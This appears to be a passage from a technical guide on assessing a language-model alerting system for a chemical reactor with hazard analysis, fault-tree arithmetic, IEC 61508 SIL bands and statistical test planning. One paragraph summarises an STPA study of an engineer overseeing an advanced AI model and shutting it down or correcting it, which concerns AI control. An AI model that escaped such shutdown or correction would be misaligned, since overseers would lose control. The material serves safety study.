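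A team can easily miss the delayed reduction in a HAZOP of the alert, because every fact in the message is correct, the message arrives on time, and both recommendations are sensible. The danger comes from the order in which the operator carries them out. A team that only compared messages with the design intention might well pass this one unless the intention specified the order.

The last step is to find the causes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls these loss scenarios, meaning states or events that may lead to an unsafe control action. A careful operator might leave the feed alone at 11 bar because the alert attributed the reading to a sensor fault, the last three such alerts were right, and the reading from the trip's separate sensor is on another page of the display. Each cause has a different remedy. Without changing the model, the plant could require the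 operator to reduce the feed above 9 bar regardless of the suspected cause, or it could show both sensor readings beside the alert. The supplier could change the model so that it suggests a sensor fault only when the two readings disagree.

STPA also applies to the people who maintain the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* examines data scientists who modify language models that call other software. It covers control actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. At the reactor, engineers could fail to update the model after a contractor renumbers the valves, so it would keep using the old numbers. They could also install an update during a pressure rise or before they finish testing it. An analysis that began with the text on the screen would miss these errors.

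### Published analyses of language-model systems

*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) applies STPA to language models used for information analysis and decision support. It identifies risks from the tool's behaviour and from people's interaction with the model. Because the models can respond differently to the same input, the paper argues for careful human oversight, supported by validation practices and training for engineers. It also calls for empirical research into whether these measures work in real settings.

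The two groups of risk fit the reactor example well. An FMEA of the computer would leave out most of what happens between the operator and the text. But the proposed remedies are intended for engineers, who can usually set a doubtful answer aside and check it the next day. An operator facing a pressure rise may have only a few minutes, so training and oversight could be less effective in a control room.

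*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a company software engineer who supervises an advanced AI model and can send it chat commands or shut down the running instance. The engineer acts unsafely by shutting the model down while it is working normally, not shutting it down once it has stopped responding through the chat interface, shutting it down before it is clear that it is unresponsive, or waiting until it has refused several commands. Similarly, the engineer can fail to send a chat command when the model is not completing its task as specified, send one unnecessarily when it is working normally, or send one too late, after it has finished the task badly.

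In this analysis the engineer controls the model, whereas at the reactor the model informs an operator who controls the plant. The engineer has to judge partly from the model's replies whether it needs correcting, and the operator may likewise have to judge an alert partly from its wording. Both would therefore benefit from independent feedback, such as separate monitoring for the engineer or a gauge for the operator.

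A team can use these two studies to check its own list of hazards, but it still has to estimate how often those hazards would occur in its own reactor. STPA produces no probabilities, and neither study concerns a process plant.

### When the advice causes the danger

The earlier calculation for the reactor without a usable relief valve gave 0.0001 bursts a year, exactly the target. But it counted only the 0.1 dangerous pressure rises a year that would have happened anyway.

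Suppose the model also makes twelve wrong recommendations a year, and 1% of them lead to a dangerous rise. Most do no harm because the operator rejects them or because the plant can absorb the mistake. The remaining 1% adds 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 demands a year, more than the original 0.1. The alert gives no protection against these new demands. The operator is already following the advice, and a model that has misjudged the situation may not correct itself in time. Only the trip remains:

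Original rises: 0.1 × 0.01 (trip fails) × 0.1 (alert and operator fail) = 0.0001 bursts a year.

Rises caused by advice: 0.12 × 0.01 (trip fails) = 0.0012 bursts a year.

The total is 0.0013 bursts a year. Without the adviser, the trip alone would handle the original 0.1 demands a year, and the frequency would be 0.001. The adviser therefore increases the risk by about 30%, even though it helps the operator stop nine out of ten of the original rises.

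A fault tree shows the mistake in the simpler calculation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that this kind of diagram uses logic gates to show how component failures combine into a system failure. A burst requires a pressure rise that both the trip and the alert fail to stop. The model appears twice in the tree, as a possible cause of the rise and as part of the protection against it. Multiplying the probabilities of the rise and of the protection failing as if they were independent would therefore make the plant look safer than it is.

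If advice causes *x* dangerous rises a year, the burst frequency is 0.0001 + 0.01*x*. The adviser has no net effect on burst frequency when this equals 0.001, which gives *x* = 0.09, or about one rise every eleven years. With twelve wrong recommendations a year, the adviser increases burst frequency if more than 0.75% of them cause a dangerous rise. The assumed 1% is only slightly higher, and few plants could measure the difference with confidence.

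Meeting the target is much harder than breaking even. If the alert and operator together fail on one original rise in ten, those rises use up the whole allowance of 0.0001 bursts a year, and the advice must not cause any more rises. If they fail on 9.75%, the advice can cause at most 0.00025 rises a year, or one in 4,000 years. If they fail on only 5%, the limit is 0.005 caused rises a year, so at most one wrong recommendation in 2,400 can lead to danger. Even if they stopped every original rise, the limit would be only 0.01 a year, because the trip fails to stop one caused rise in a hundred.

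These figures may understate how often the operator would correct bad actions. A conventional alarm that does not depend on the model might prompt the operator to reverse half of them before they place a demand on the trip. Advice would then cause 0.06 demands a year, and bursts would fall to 0.0007 a year. The plant would be safer than without the adviser, but its burst rate would still be seven times the target.

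Under the 1997 IEC draft, if a team does not designate a control system as safety-related, it cannot claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.088 a year, for that system. The team must also support the claim with operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis, or an industry database. Applying this rule to an adviser on which the plant does not rely is an analogy, because an adviser acts only through a person, but both kinds of system can place demands on the trip.

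By that analogy, the designer of the extra alarm would have to allow for at least 0.088 added demands a year, almost as many as the 0.1 that doubled the burst frequency in the earlier example. The designer could install a more reliable trip, or treat the adviser as safety-related and meet the resulting requirements. A note in the same draft also suggests considering whether a change to the process or equipment could eliminate a dangerous sequence. At the reactor, a mechanical stop could prevent anyone from closing the cooling valve beyond a safe minimum, whatever the alert recommends.

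## The failure probability required and the evidence it takes

The burst calculations assumed a failure probability for each of the trip, the model and the operator. IEC 61508 gives engineers a method for calculating the trip's probability from its hardware. It has no equivalent method for the model, so a team that wants a figure for the model has to estimate it by testing.

### The SIL bands

IEC 61508 measures safety integrity in two ways, depending on how often the plant needs the safety function. If demands come no more than once a year, the function is in low-demand mode and the measure is its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). If demands come more often, or the function controls the plant continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

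| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A pressure trip should be judged by the probability that it is broken when the pressure rises, because a broken trip does no harm until then. How often the system fails matters more for a controller that keeps cooling water flowing, since its failure can do harm immediately.

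The reactor's alert belongs in the low-demand column because dangerous rises come once in ten years. Bad advice fits the other column better because the model can give it on any night. In the earlier example, if the alert and operator failed on 5% of the original rises, advice could cause at most 0.005 further rises a year. That is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The comparison is loose because a rise caused by advice is a demand on the trip, not a failed safety function. Still, the alert's target on demand is just short of SIL 1, so showing that the model causes almost no rises may be harder than showing that it catches most of them.

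### What the calculation covers

Suppose the trip's hardware develops 0.02 hidden dangerous faults a year, or one every fifty years. Technicians test the whole trip once a year and repair any fault they find. A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time. This is the PFD assumed for the trip so far, at the strict end of SIL 1. Testing every six months would halve it to 0.005, in the SIL 2 band.

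The calculation works only for faults that occur at random and that repair removes. For systematic failures, such as a pressure limit entered in the wrong unit, IEC 61508 relies instead on rigour in development, graded as systematic capability. The draft of Part 3 (IEC, 2025) has one annex on choosing techniques and another on the properties that software needs for systematic capability. IEC's list of changes in the third edition also includes a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability. A SIL 2 function needs hardware whose calculated PFD falls in the SIL 2 band and software developed with matching rigour, a requirement that includes no error rate.

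A model's measured accuracy therefore cannot be read as a SIL. Suppose the reactor's model decides every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, whether to raise an alert. If a dangerous rise occurs once in ten years and requires one alert, a model that never raises an alert is right more than 99.999% of the time, but its PFD is 1 because it misses every dangerous rise.

The note on AI hardware in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British posting of the draft Part 1, allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the computer that runs a model of any technology class, but such a SIL covers hardware failures, not the alerts.

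### The case for measuring anyway

Systematic failures are fixed, but the moments at which they occur are not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that an assessor is uncertain about which inputs make the software fail and about which inputs the software will meet. Both kinds of uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next demand is *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 when the software fails dangerously on *x* and 0 when it does not, then

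PFD = sum over all *x* of *F*(*x*) × *P*(*x*).

The frequencies *P*(*x*) make up the operational profile. Because of them, the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

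Another reason to measure trained models is that no long record links a language model's training procedure to its failures in use. A team can also test a model on a thousand recorded pressure rises in an afternoon, whereas waiting for a thousand to occur at this plant would take 10,000 years.

One objection to measuring a model's failure probability is that the figure looks more reliable than it is. Given 0.03 for the model and 0.01 for the trip, a reader will multiply them, even though the assumptions behind the first are much less well supported. Zhao also objects that a low average failure probability does not establish safety without an analysis of harm and exposure. An alert that fails once in a hundred demands is less useful than it sounds if it always fails on the fastest rise. These objections are good reasons not to accept a model on its test results alone, but testing is still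 useful because a bad result is informative even when a good one is open to doubt. Ten failures in 59 tests, for example, would in practice rule out a failure probability of 0.05.

### How many tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails a test, and suppose that the tests are independent. The model passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants a model with an unacceptable *p* to have only a small chance, α, of passing them all:

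(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number is

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. For failures over time, the corresponding condition is e^(−λ*t*) ≤ α, where λ is the failure rate and *t* is the time without failure.

| Limit to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
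|---|---|
| 0.05 per demand | 59 tests |
| 0.01 per demand | 299 tests |
| 0.001 per demand | 2,995 tests |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour | about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |

The number of failure-free tests required is approximately three divided by the limit on the failure probability. The 95% confidence level means that a model that fails 5% of the time or more would pass all 59 tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

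Even a model that fails on 1% of demands, a fifth of the permitted rate, has just a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests. A team can allow one failure if it runs 93 tests, or two if it runs 124, but it has to choose the plan beforehand. If it retrains the model after a failure and runs the same 59 scenarios again, passing may only show that the model has learned those scenarios.

In the reactor example, the alert and the operator together are allowed to fail on at most one demand in ten. Suppose the designer allocates half of this failure probability to the model, giving it a limit of 0.05. The team then needs 59 dangerous pressure rises in which the model produces a correct and timely alert. At one rise every ten years, this would take 590 years with one reactor, or 59 years with ten identical reactors.

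The team therefore has to use recorded rises from other plants, or a simulator that computes how pressure, temperature and cooling flow would develop. A simulator can easily run 59 tests, or even 299. The difficulty is then whether the tests resemble the rises that the reactor will have.

Evidence about rises caused by advice is harder to collect. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than 0.005 times a year, the team would need about 600 years of operation without one. Replaying old data would show what the model would have recommended on quiet nights, but no operator acted on those recommendations, so the team would have to estimate separately how many would have led to danger.

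### An unrepresentative operational profile

Suppose 80% of dangerous rises come from a cooling valve and 20% from a failing pump. The model fails on 1% of the valve cases and 21% of the pump cases, so its PFD is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05. If only 5% of the team's test scenarios involve the pump, the team will estimate the PFD as 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.02. Running more tests with the same mix of scenarios will make this estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

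A team can test pump failures more often than they occur and then weight the results by the failures' real frequency. Zhao warns that weighting cannot make up for cases the team never tested. The real frequencies are also uncertain, because a plant that averages one dangerous rise every ten years has perhaps two on record. If the plant later changes its feed or equipment, even a profile that was once correct no longer matches its operation (distribution shift).

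A profile for a language model must also cover the different forms the same event can take in the model's input. Two operators may describe the same valve repair in different words, and a software update may change the layout of the sensor values. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A trip with a fixed limit has no comparable weakness. If the team tests each scenario in only one format, it has tested only part of each demand.

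### Correlated tests

A team short of recorded rises may take thirty of them and make ten variants of each, with small changes to the readings and the notes. It now has 300 tests, apparently enough for a limit of 0.01. But a model that misunderstands one variant will probably misunderstand its neighbours. If *m* is the number of tests in a cluster and ρ the correlation between their outcomes, a standard approximation for the number of independent tests that carry the same information is

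*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55.

This is fewer than 59, so the 300 tests do not quite support even a limit of 0.05. The team also cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect result, because 300 passes look the same whether or not the tests were independent. The team has to take a value for the correlation from other tests in which the model failed.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave language models saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and asked for the official hazard statements of nine substances, ten times each. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed all ten times on three substances and never failed on the other six, so the repetitions added almost no new information. A correlation of 0.5 may therefore be too low an assumption when a team repeats the same scenario.

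The best model in the study, GPT-5-mini, did not fail in 90 runs. Tunctürk and colleagues put the upper end of its estimated failure probability at 0.036 when they treated the runs as independent, and at 0.335 when they counted substances instead of runs. The first figure would fit within the reactor model's budget of 0.05, but the second is nearly seven times that budget. The range covers different prior assumptions but leaves out sampling uncertainty, so neither figure is a 95% limit.

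*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes the simpler view that each run of a model is an independent trial, and uses the failure rate to predict how many failures to expect in sustained operation. This is reasonable for estimating how often one prompt will go wrong if users send it repeatedly, but it cannot replace a varied sample of pressure rises.

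### Uncertain grading

Someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice was a failure, whereas a tester can see whether a trip has opened its contacts. If the paragraph names the right valve but describes the rise as "gradual", one engineer may accept it and another may not.

If the graders overlook one dangerous error in five, at random, the team must show that the rate of detected failures is below 0.04 in order to show that the true failure probability is below 0.05. This takes 74 tests instead of 59, a small increase. But if the graders check every reading and never check valve numbers, they will miss every wrong valve, and running more tests will not reveal those errors.

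Graders can also reject good alerts. If they wrongly reject 2% of them, even a perfect model has a 70% chance of at least one recorded failure in 59 tests. The team will want to recheck the rejected alerts, but this is fair only if it rechecks the passed alerts just as carefully.

Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some wrong answers from language models, particularly on difficult questions. Using another model as the grader makes large tests practical, but it can give higher grades to longer answers or answers like its own. Zhao proposes that experts audit a sample of the grades so that the estimate can account for grading error. For the reactor, it would be simpler to restrict the alert to the fixed fields discussed under hazard analysis, since a program could then check location, severity and action against the scenario.

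### Changes to the model or prompt

The 59 tests apply to one configuration. For a language model, Zhao includes in that configuration the weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each input), the settings for picking tokens, any retrieved documents, and the filters and routing around the model. A plant engineer who adds "be brief" to the instructions has changed the configuration, and the old tests do not show whether the effect is trivial.

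According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469, when a model keeps improving in use, the earlier verification and validation lose their value as evidence as its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. A supplier can change a model it hosts without the plant doing anything. Tunctürk and colleagues identified two of their three models by general names rather than dated versions, so someone who repeats their tests next year may be testing different models. The reactor's model runs on the plant's own computer, which makes it easier to freeze. If the team automates its tests and has fresh scenarios, it can also repeat them after every change.

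### How far testing can go

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of life-critical software, around 10⁻⁷ an hour and below. The main obstacle is the 30 million hours of testing shown in the table. They also rejected the idea of avoiding this testing by running several separately written versions and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that would take as much testing as the original claim.

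In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference, which combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs. If an assessor with no useful prior knowledge sees a system run for a given time without failure, they can expect only about an even chance that it will run as long again without failure. The same holds for demands. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing, a system that has passed 59 demands has a 60/119 chance, or 50.4%, of passing the next 59. A much stronger claim needs support from something other than the tests.

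Neither argument rules out the reactor's target, because a limit of 0.05 is far higher than the failure probabilities those arguments address, and running 59 tests is feasible. Both arguments would apply fully if someone wanted a language model to replace a SIL 4 trip.

Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires assessors to express their prior knowledge as a complete probability distribution, which few could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference offers a partial solution. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor state only a few beliefs, such as being 90% sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.01. They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and find the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction after the tests.

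For the alert, this belief says nothing about the remaining 10%, so before any tests the worst case is that the model always fails there. The expected PFD is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. After 59 failure-free tests, a model that always fails is no longer possible, and one that often fails is very unlikely. The worst expected PFD that any permitted prior can still produce is about 0.011. Even an assessor who is only 10% sure of the initial belief reaches about 0.028. (This is an expected value, which is a different claim from a 95% limit.)

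The method gives no useful result to an assessor with no initial belief. For conventional software, that belief comes from evidence such as code analysis and the quality of development. It is hard to say what would justify an initial belief of even 10% for a general-purpose language model. The calculation also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect, a problem Salako and Zhao had examined in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Conservative inference deals with uncertainty about the prior, but it does not correct the error that results from testing the wrong pressure rises.

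### Software proven in use

IEC 61508 accepts experience in place of some development evidence. Under the 2010 edition, a developer can treat an existing element as proven in use if its functionality is clearly restricted and specified, and if documents show that dangerous systematic faults are sufficiently unlikely. The evidence must concern a specific configuration, and the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough. Annex D of Part 7 covers the statistics, using the same reasoning as the test formula. The method assumes that demands are distributed as in real operation, that runs are independent, and that there is a reliable way to detect failures.

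Even if millions of people have used a language model, that use does not count as evidence here, because the model's functionality is not restricted and very few users have asked it about pressure in a reactor. A record of the alerting product's own use would be more relevant. A hundred similar reactors using the same version would together have ten dangerous pressure rises a year and reach 59 in about six years, but few suppliers would leave a language model unchanged for that long.

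Failures would also be hard to notice. If the model gives no warning but a conventional alarm sounds and the operator reduces the feed, there is no incident that anyone has to report. To find these failures, the supplier would have to compare every pressure rise with the model's log at all hundred sites.

According to IEC (2026), Annex D of the third edition has new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". IEC's summary mentions no relaxation for trained software. A supplier planning to rely on operating experience should read the published annex before collecting that experience.

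### Reliability methods for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, the most developed attempt to apply these ideas to language models. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile. The method divides tasks into domains and subdomains, uses results from one subdomain to inform estimates for related ones, and then weights the estimates by how often each kind of task occurs.

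"Imprecise" means that the assessor gives a range of priors rather than a single one, and the method produces a range of answers. In a much simplified version for the reactor, the assessor might express prior belief as one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary passes. After 59 real passes, the expected failure probability lies between 1/63 and 3/63, or about 0.016 to 0.048.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of programming problems and two of reading comprehension, starting a new session for each task so that the outcomes would be independent. They had no record of real use, so they used the relative sizes of the datasets as the operational profile. A wrong guess at the profile would distort the estimate much more for some models than for others. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly in one reading set and 55% in the other, so its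 overall figure would fall from about 87% to about 59% if the harder set's weight rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, so its overall figure would hardly change.

Other results need caution. With the study's weights, GPT-4o's published accuracies imply about 68% overall, well below the roughly 80% of the other three models, yet the paper ranks it second. When the researchers compared their method with simpler ones on simulated data with a known answer, the median reported for HIP-LLM fell below its own 90% interval in two of the three large-sample cases, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. Their check on dependence is also weak, because they represented it by raising the success rate on one dataset instead of making failures cluster.

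A 2026 successor, *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues), treats dependence more seriously by considering sessions in which the model keeps earlier exchanges in its input. It assumes that a session is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own success rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Failures then come in runs, as they might if the model misreads the shift notes early in the night and the mistake affects every later alert. Experiments with models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four datasets suggest that ignoring this dependence can make reliability estimates overconfident. A plant could avoid much of the problem by clearing the model's context before each alert, but the model could then no longer use what it had learned from the previous hour.

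Tunctürk and colleagues also built on HIP-LLM to estimate the reliability of several models working together. Their task, giving the hazard statements for a substance, is closer to the reactor case than programming problems are, because a wrong statement could hurt someone. It is also much easier to grade, since each answer either matches the official record or does not. They too assumed a profile, in which 80% of requests would concern substances with more than one hazard statement.

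None of these studies measured a profile in real use and then checked the predicted failure rate against later operation. Zhao includes that check in a proposed research programme, which he presents as untested. He gives an invented example of how to decide whether to accept a customer-support model. The limit is 2.5% serious failures, the estimate is 1.8%, and the upper 95% bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance even though the estimate is below the limit. The reactor team could apply the same rule with its limit of 0.05, but it would first need a defensible account of how the next dangerous rise is likely to begin.

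## Development requirements for software that is trained

Passing 59 tests could support the limit of 0.05 for the alerting model, but IEC 61508 also requires evidence of how developers made the software. Under Part 3, they build systematic capability by specifying what the software must do, designing it so that a reviewer can trace each part to a requirement, using techniques suited to the required rigour, testing each module, verifying every step and controlling later changes. These tasks all assume that a person decided how the software should behave.

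People write only part of a trained model. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 distinguishes a model from its parameters. In the case of the reactor's language model, the model in this sense is a program that performs a fixed series of calculations, and the parameters are the numbers it uses. Programmers wrote the program, so engineers can check it like any other software, but it contains almost no knowledge of reactors. Anything learned in training about cooling valves is in the parameters, which nobody wrote and nobody can review line by line.

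### From specification to modification

The specification for the automatic trip can be one sentence: stop the feed within two seconds of the pressure reaching 12 bar. The first problem described in clause 9.2 of TR 5469 is that a trained model has no such specification. Its place is taken by the choice of training data and the loss function, a formula that scores the model's errors during training. If the data contains a thousand past pressure rises marked "alert" or "no alert", the marks imply a criterion for what counts as dangerous, but an engineer can't review that criterion because nobody has stated it.

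This also makes requirements harder to trace. An engineer can follow the trip's 12-bar limit from the specification to a line of code and on to a test. Annex A illustrates the difficulty for trained models with a requirement to detect all pedestrians on the road, which would need a definition of every possible case, including a person in a wheelchair. As a partial solution, it describes how some standards for protective sensors break person detection into measurable functions, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels, whatever technology produces it. The reactor team could likewise require an alert within 30 seconds whenever the pressure has risen by more than 0.2 bar a minute for three minutes. Engineers could trace this requirement to tests, but still not to particular parameters.

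Designers of ordinary safety software try to keep protective measures from interfering with one another so that they can verify each one separately. A team that corrects a model by training it cannot verify each correction separately. For example, if the model often misses failing pumps and the team adds 500 examples of them to the training data, the model's response to a stuck valve may also change. No identifiable part of the model deals only with pumps, so the team has to repeat the valve tests as well as test the pump correction.

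Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists graded techniques for each stage of development. In the 2010 edition, the grades run from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", and a developer has to justify omitting a highly recommended technique. Many of the techniques prevent particular human mistakes. A coding standard, for example, bans constructions that programmers often misuse, but it does not prevent typical training mistakes, such as mislabelled examples or a data set that contains no start-ups.

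Module testing has a similar problem. Testers normally design some tests from the requirements and others from the structure of the code. In ordinary software, the requirements and structure correspond. For example, the trip's 12-bar requirement becomes a comparison in the code, and tests at 11.9 and 12.1 bar exercise both of its outcomes. A neural network typically has no such branches and performs much the same calculations for every input, so a single test can execute nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about other inputs. According to TR 5469, this lack of correspondence makes many existing test techniques inefficient for data-driven AI, and some ineffective.

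Engineers can rarely extract readable rules from a large network, so they usually verify it indirectly by examining how developers built it and what data they used. ISO and IEC suggest four questions for this. Does the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis? Does the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario? Is the test data large and diverse enough? Do the model's results stay the same across inputs that a person would treat as the same case?

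Testing every variation is rarely possible. If the reactor team describes pressure rises by five attributes with four values each, such as cause, speed, operating mode, feed rate and wording of the shift note, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. For medium-level requirements, Annex C of TR 5469 suggests pair-wise coverage of the most relevant risk factors, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Here, 16 well-chosen scenarios are enough, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when a slow rise, a start-up and a misleading note coincide. For high-level requirements, the team would set a stricter standard where the risk justifies it, such as covering every combination of three values. Such a set shows that the tests are broad, but it does not replace a statistical sample of real demands.

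Modification begins with an impact analysis, which identifies the parts of the software that a change could affect. In ordinary software, this often lets engineers limit retesting to a few modules. Retraining a model can change any of its responses, so engineers may have to retest all of it. Annex A adds that teams can foresee many of the events that will require a new model, and should plan for them during development with a protocol for model changes. At the reactor, these could include a new sensor or a different feed mixture.

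### The techniques in Annex A

Annex A of TR 5469 reviews each technique in the 2010 edition of Part 3. The most common entry is that a technique is "applicable to AI technology elements as well". A note limits the annex to class I elements, so this entry is weaker than it sounds. Several entries nevertheless discuss neural networks, and they distinguish the supporting software, such as mathematical libraries, from the model. The table applies those entries to a model whose parameters engineers cannot interpret.

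| Result | Technique in Part 3 | What becomes of it for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Error-detecting codes | Can reveal corrupted parameters or messages |
| Carries over | Interface and black-box testing | Needs only inputs and outputs |
| Carries over | Response-time and memory tests | Apply to the computer and program as before |
| Needs reinterpretation | Fault detection | Must also look for unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions |
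| Needs reinterpretation | Data recording and analysis | Grows into the specification and management of training and test data |
| Needs reinterpretation | Limits on module size | Count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Needs reinterpretation | Impact analysis | Includes planned retraining and changes in the operating context |
| Largely fails | Coding standards and language subsets | Apply to the libraries, but are very difficult to apply to the model |
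| Largely fails | Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code, hardly for the whole application |
| Rejected in Annex A | Stateless design | "Not appropriate", with no reason given |

Full code coverage is hard to classify in this table. Engineers can achieve it for the program that runs the model, but it provides much less assurance there than it does for the trip, because running all of the code does not test all of the possible inputs.

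The rejection of stateless design, in which the output depends only on the current input, is puzzling. A language model with frozen parameters that starts every alert with an empty context seems to qualify.

The 2010 tables also list one technique with AI in its name, the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults, which IEC marks as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Because the entry concerns fault correction, it does not directly forbid a model that writes alerts. ISO and IEC note that the entry is under review for future editions.

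### Acceptance criteria in three stages

ISO and IEC propose a "three-stage realization principle" for cases where existing standards are not enough. The stages are data acquisition; knowledge induction, in which training and human knowledge produce the model; and processing, in which the model turns new inputs into outputs. Developers choose the properties they want at each stage, break each property into topics, find methods that address the topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. They must then show, in an overall argument, that the criteria are consistent with a general principle for accepting risk, for example that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

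Annex B of TR 5469 includes an example of a neural network that interprets a car's camera images. One desired property is specifiability, meaning that developers can state what the network should recognise. The topic linked to this property during knowledge induction is labelling. In the example, two people independently mark lane boundaries pixel by pixel, and a third marks a random 10% of the data again.

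The reactor team could use the same approach for 400 recorded pressure rises. Two engineers would independently decide whether each rise required an alert, and the criterion might be that they agree on at least 95% of them. If they disagreed on 60 cases, or 15%, the team would know before training anything that its definition of a dangerous rise was unclear. For data acquisition, a criterion could be that every reading has the correct unit and time. For processing, it could be that the recommended action stays the same when someone rewords a shift note.

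The other example is a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to estimate distances and stop before it hits something. The desired property is verifiability, and the listed evidence includes criteria that developers set in advance for when to stop testing. Without such criteria, a team could keep testing until the results looked good.

ISO and IEC put both networks in class II at usage level A1, so they do not regard every deep network in a safety function as class III. But each example covers only one property at one stage. The car example names measures such as data-set coverage without giving a minimum value. Neither example reports test results, so they illustrate how to organise an argument without showing that one has succeeded.

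### ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the car industry a more detailed framework. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448 and includes, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but involves no awareness of the surroundings.

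ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for the process or product because uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for their own project. They derive safety requirements for the AI, select an architecture and development measures, and verify and validate the result. They also analyze how the AI's insufficiencies could violate its requirements. The document does not cover the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

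ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for data. Developers analyze a data set for safety, write requirements for it, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. Reviewers can examine this work in place of the missing specification. For the reactor, a data requirement might be that at least 50 of the recorded rises come from start-ups. After release, developers collect field data and periodically re-evaluate the argument. ISO treats retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment as one topic.

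Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, organises much the same evidence around the claims that the evidence has to support. Each of its six stages ends with a pattern for part of the safety argument. In the first stage, the team at the reactor would define the model's role and its share of the risk reduction. In the second, the team would turn that share into requirements the model can meet. The team would justify the data in the third stage and the training choices in the fourth. In the fifth, the team would verify the model on data its developers had not used, and in the sixth, it would show that the requirements still hold once the model is running in the control room.

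This arrangement makes a gap in the evidence easy to find. If nobody can explain why the training data is suitable, the third stage is incomplete, even if the test results in the fifth are good. But AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 work best for a team that controls its own data and training. For example, ISO's guidance on deriving detailed requirements is for supervised learning, where each training example has a correct answer. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in ordinary text, so there is no set of correct alerts to inspect.

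### What is public about TS 22440

The future ISO/IEC TS 22440 should turn some of TR 5469's suggestions into requirements. According to DIN, Part 1 is for use with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. ISO/IEC say that AI specialists work with the functional-safety committee responsible for IEC 61508 in a joint working group. Their scope for the worked examples in Part 3 covers all types of AI unless the text states otherwise, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on security threats.

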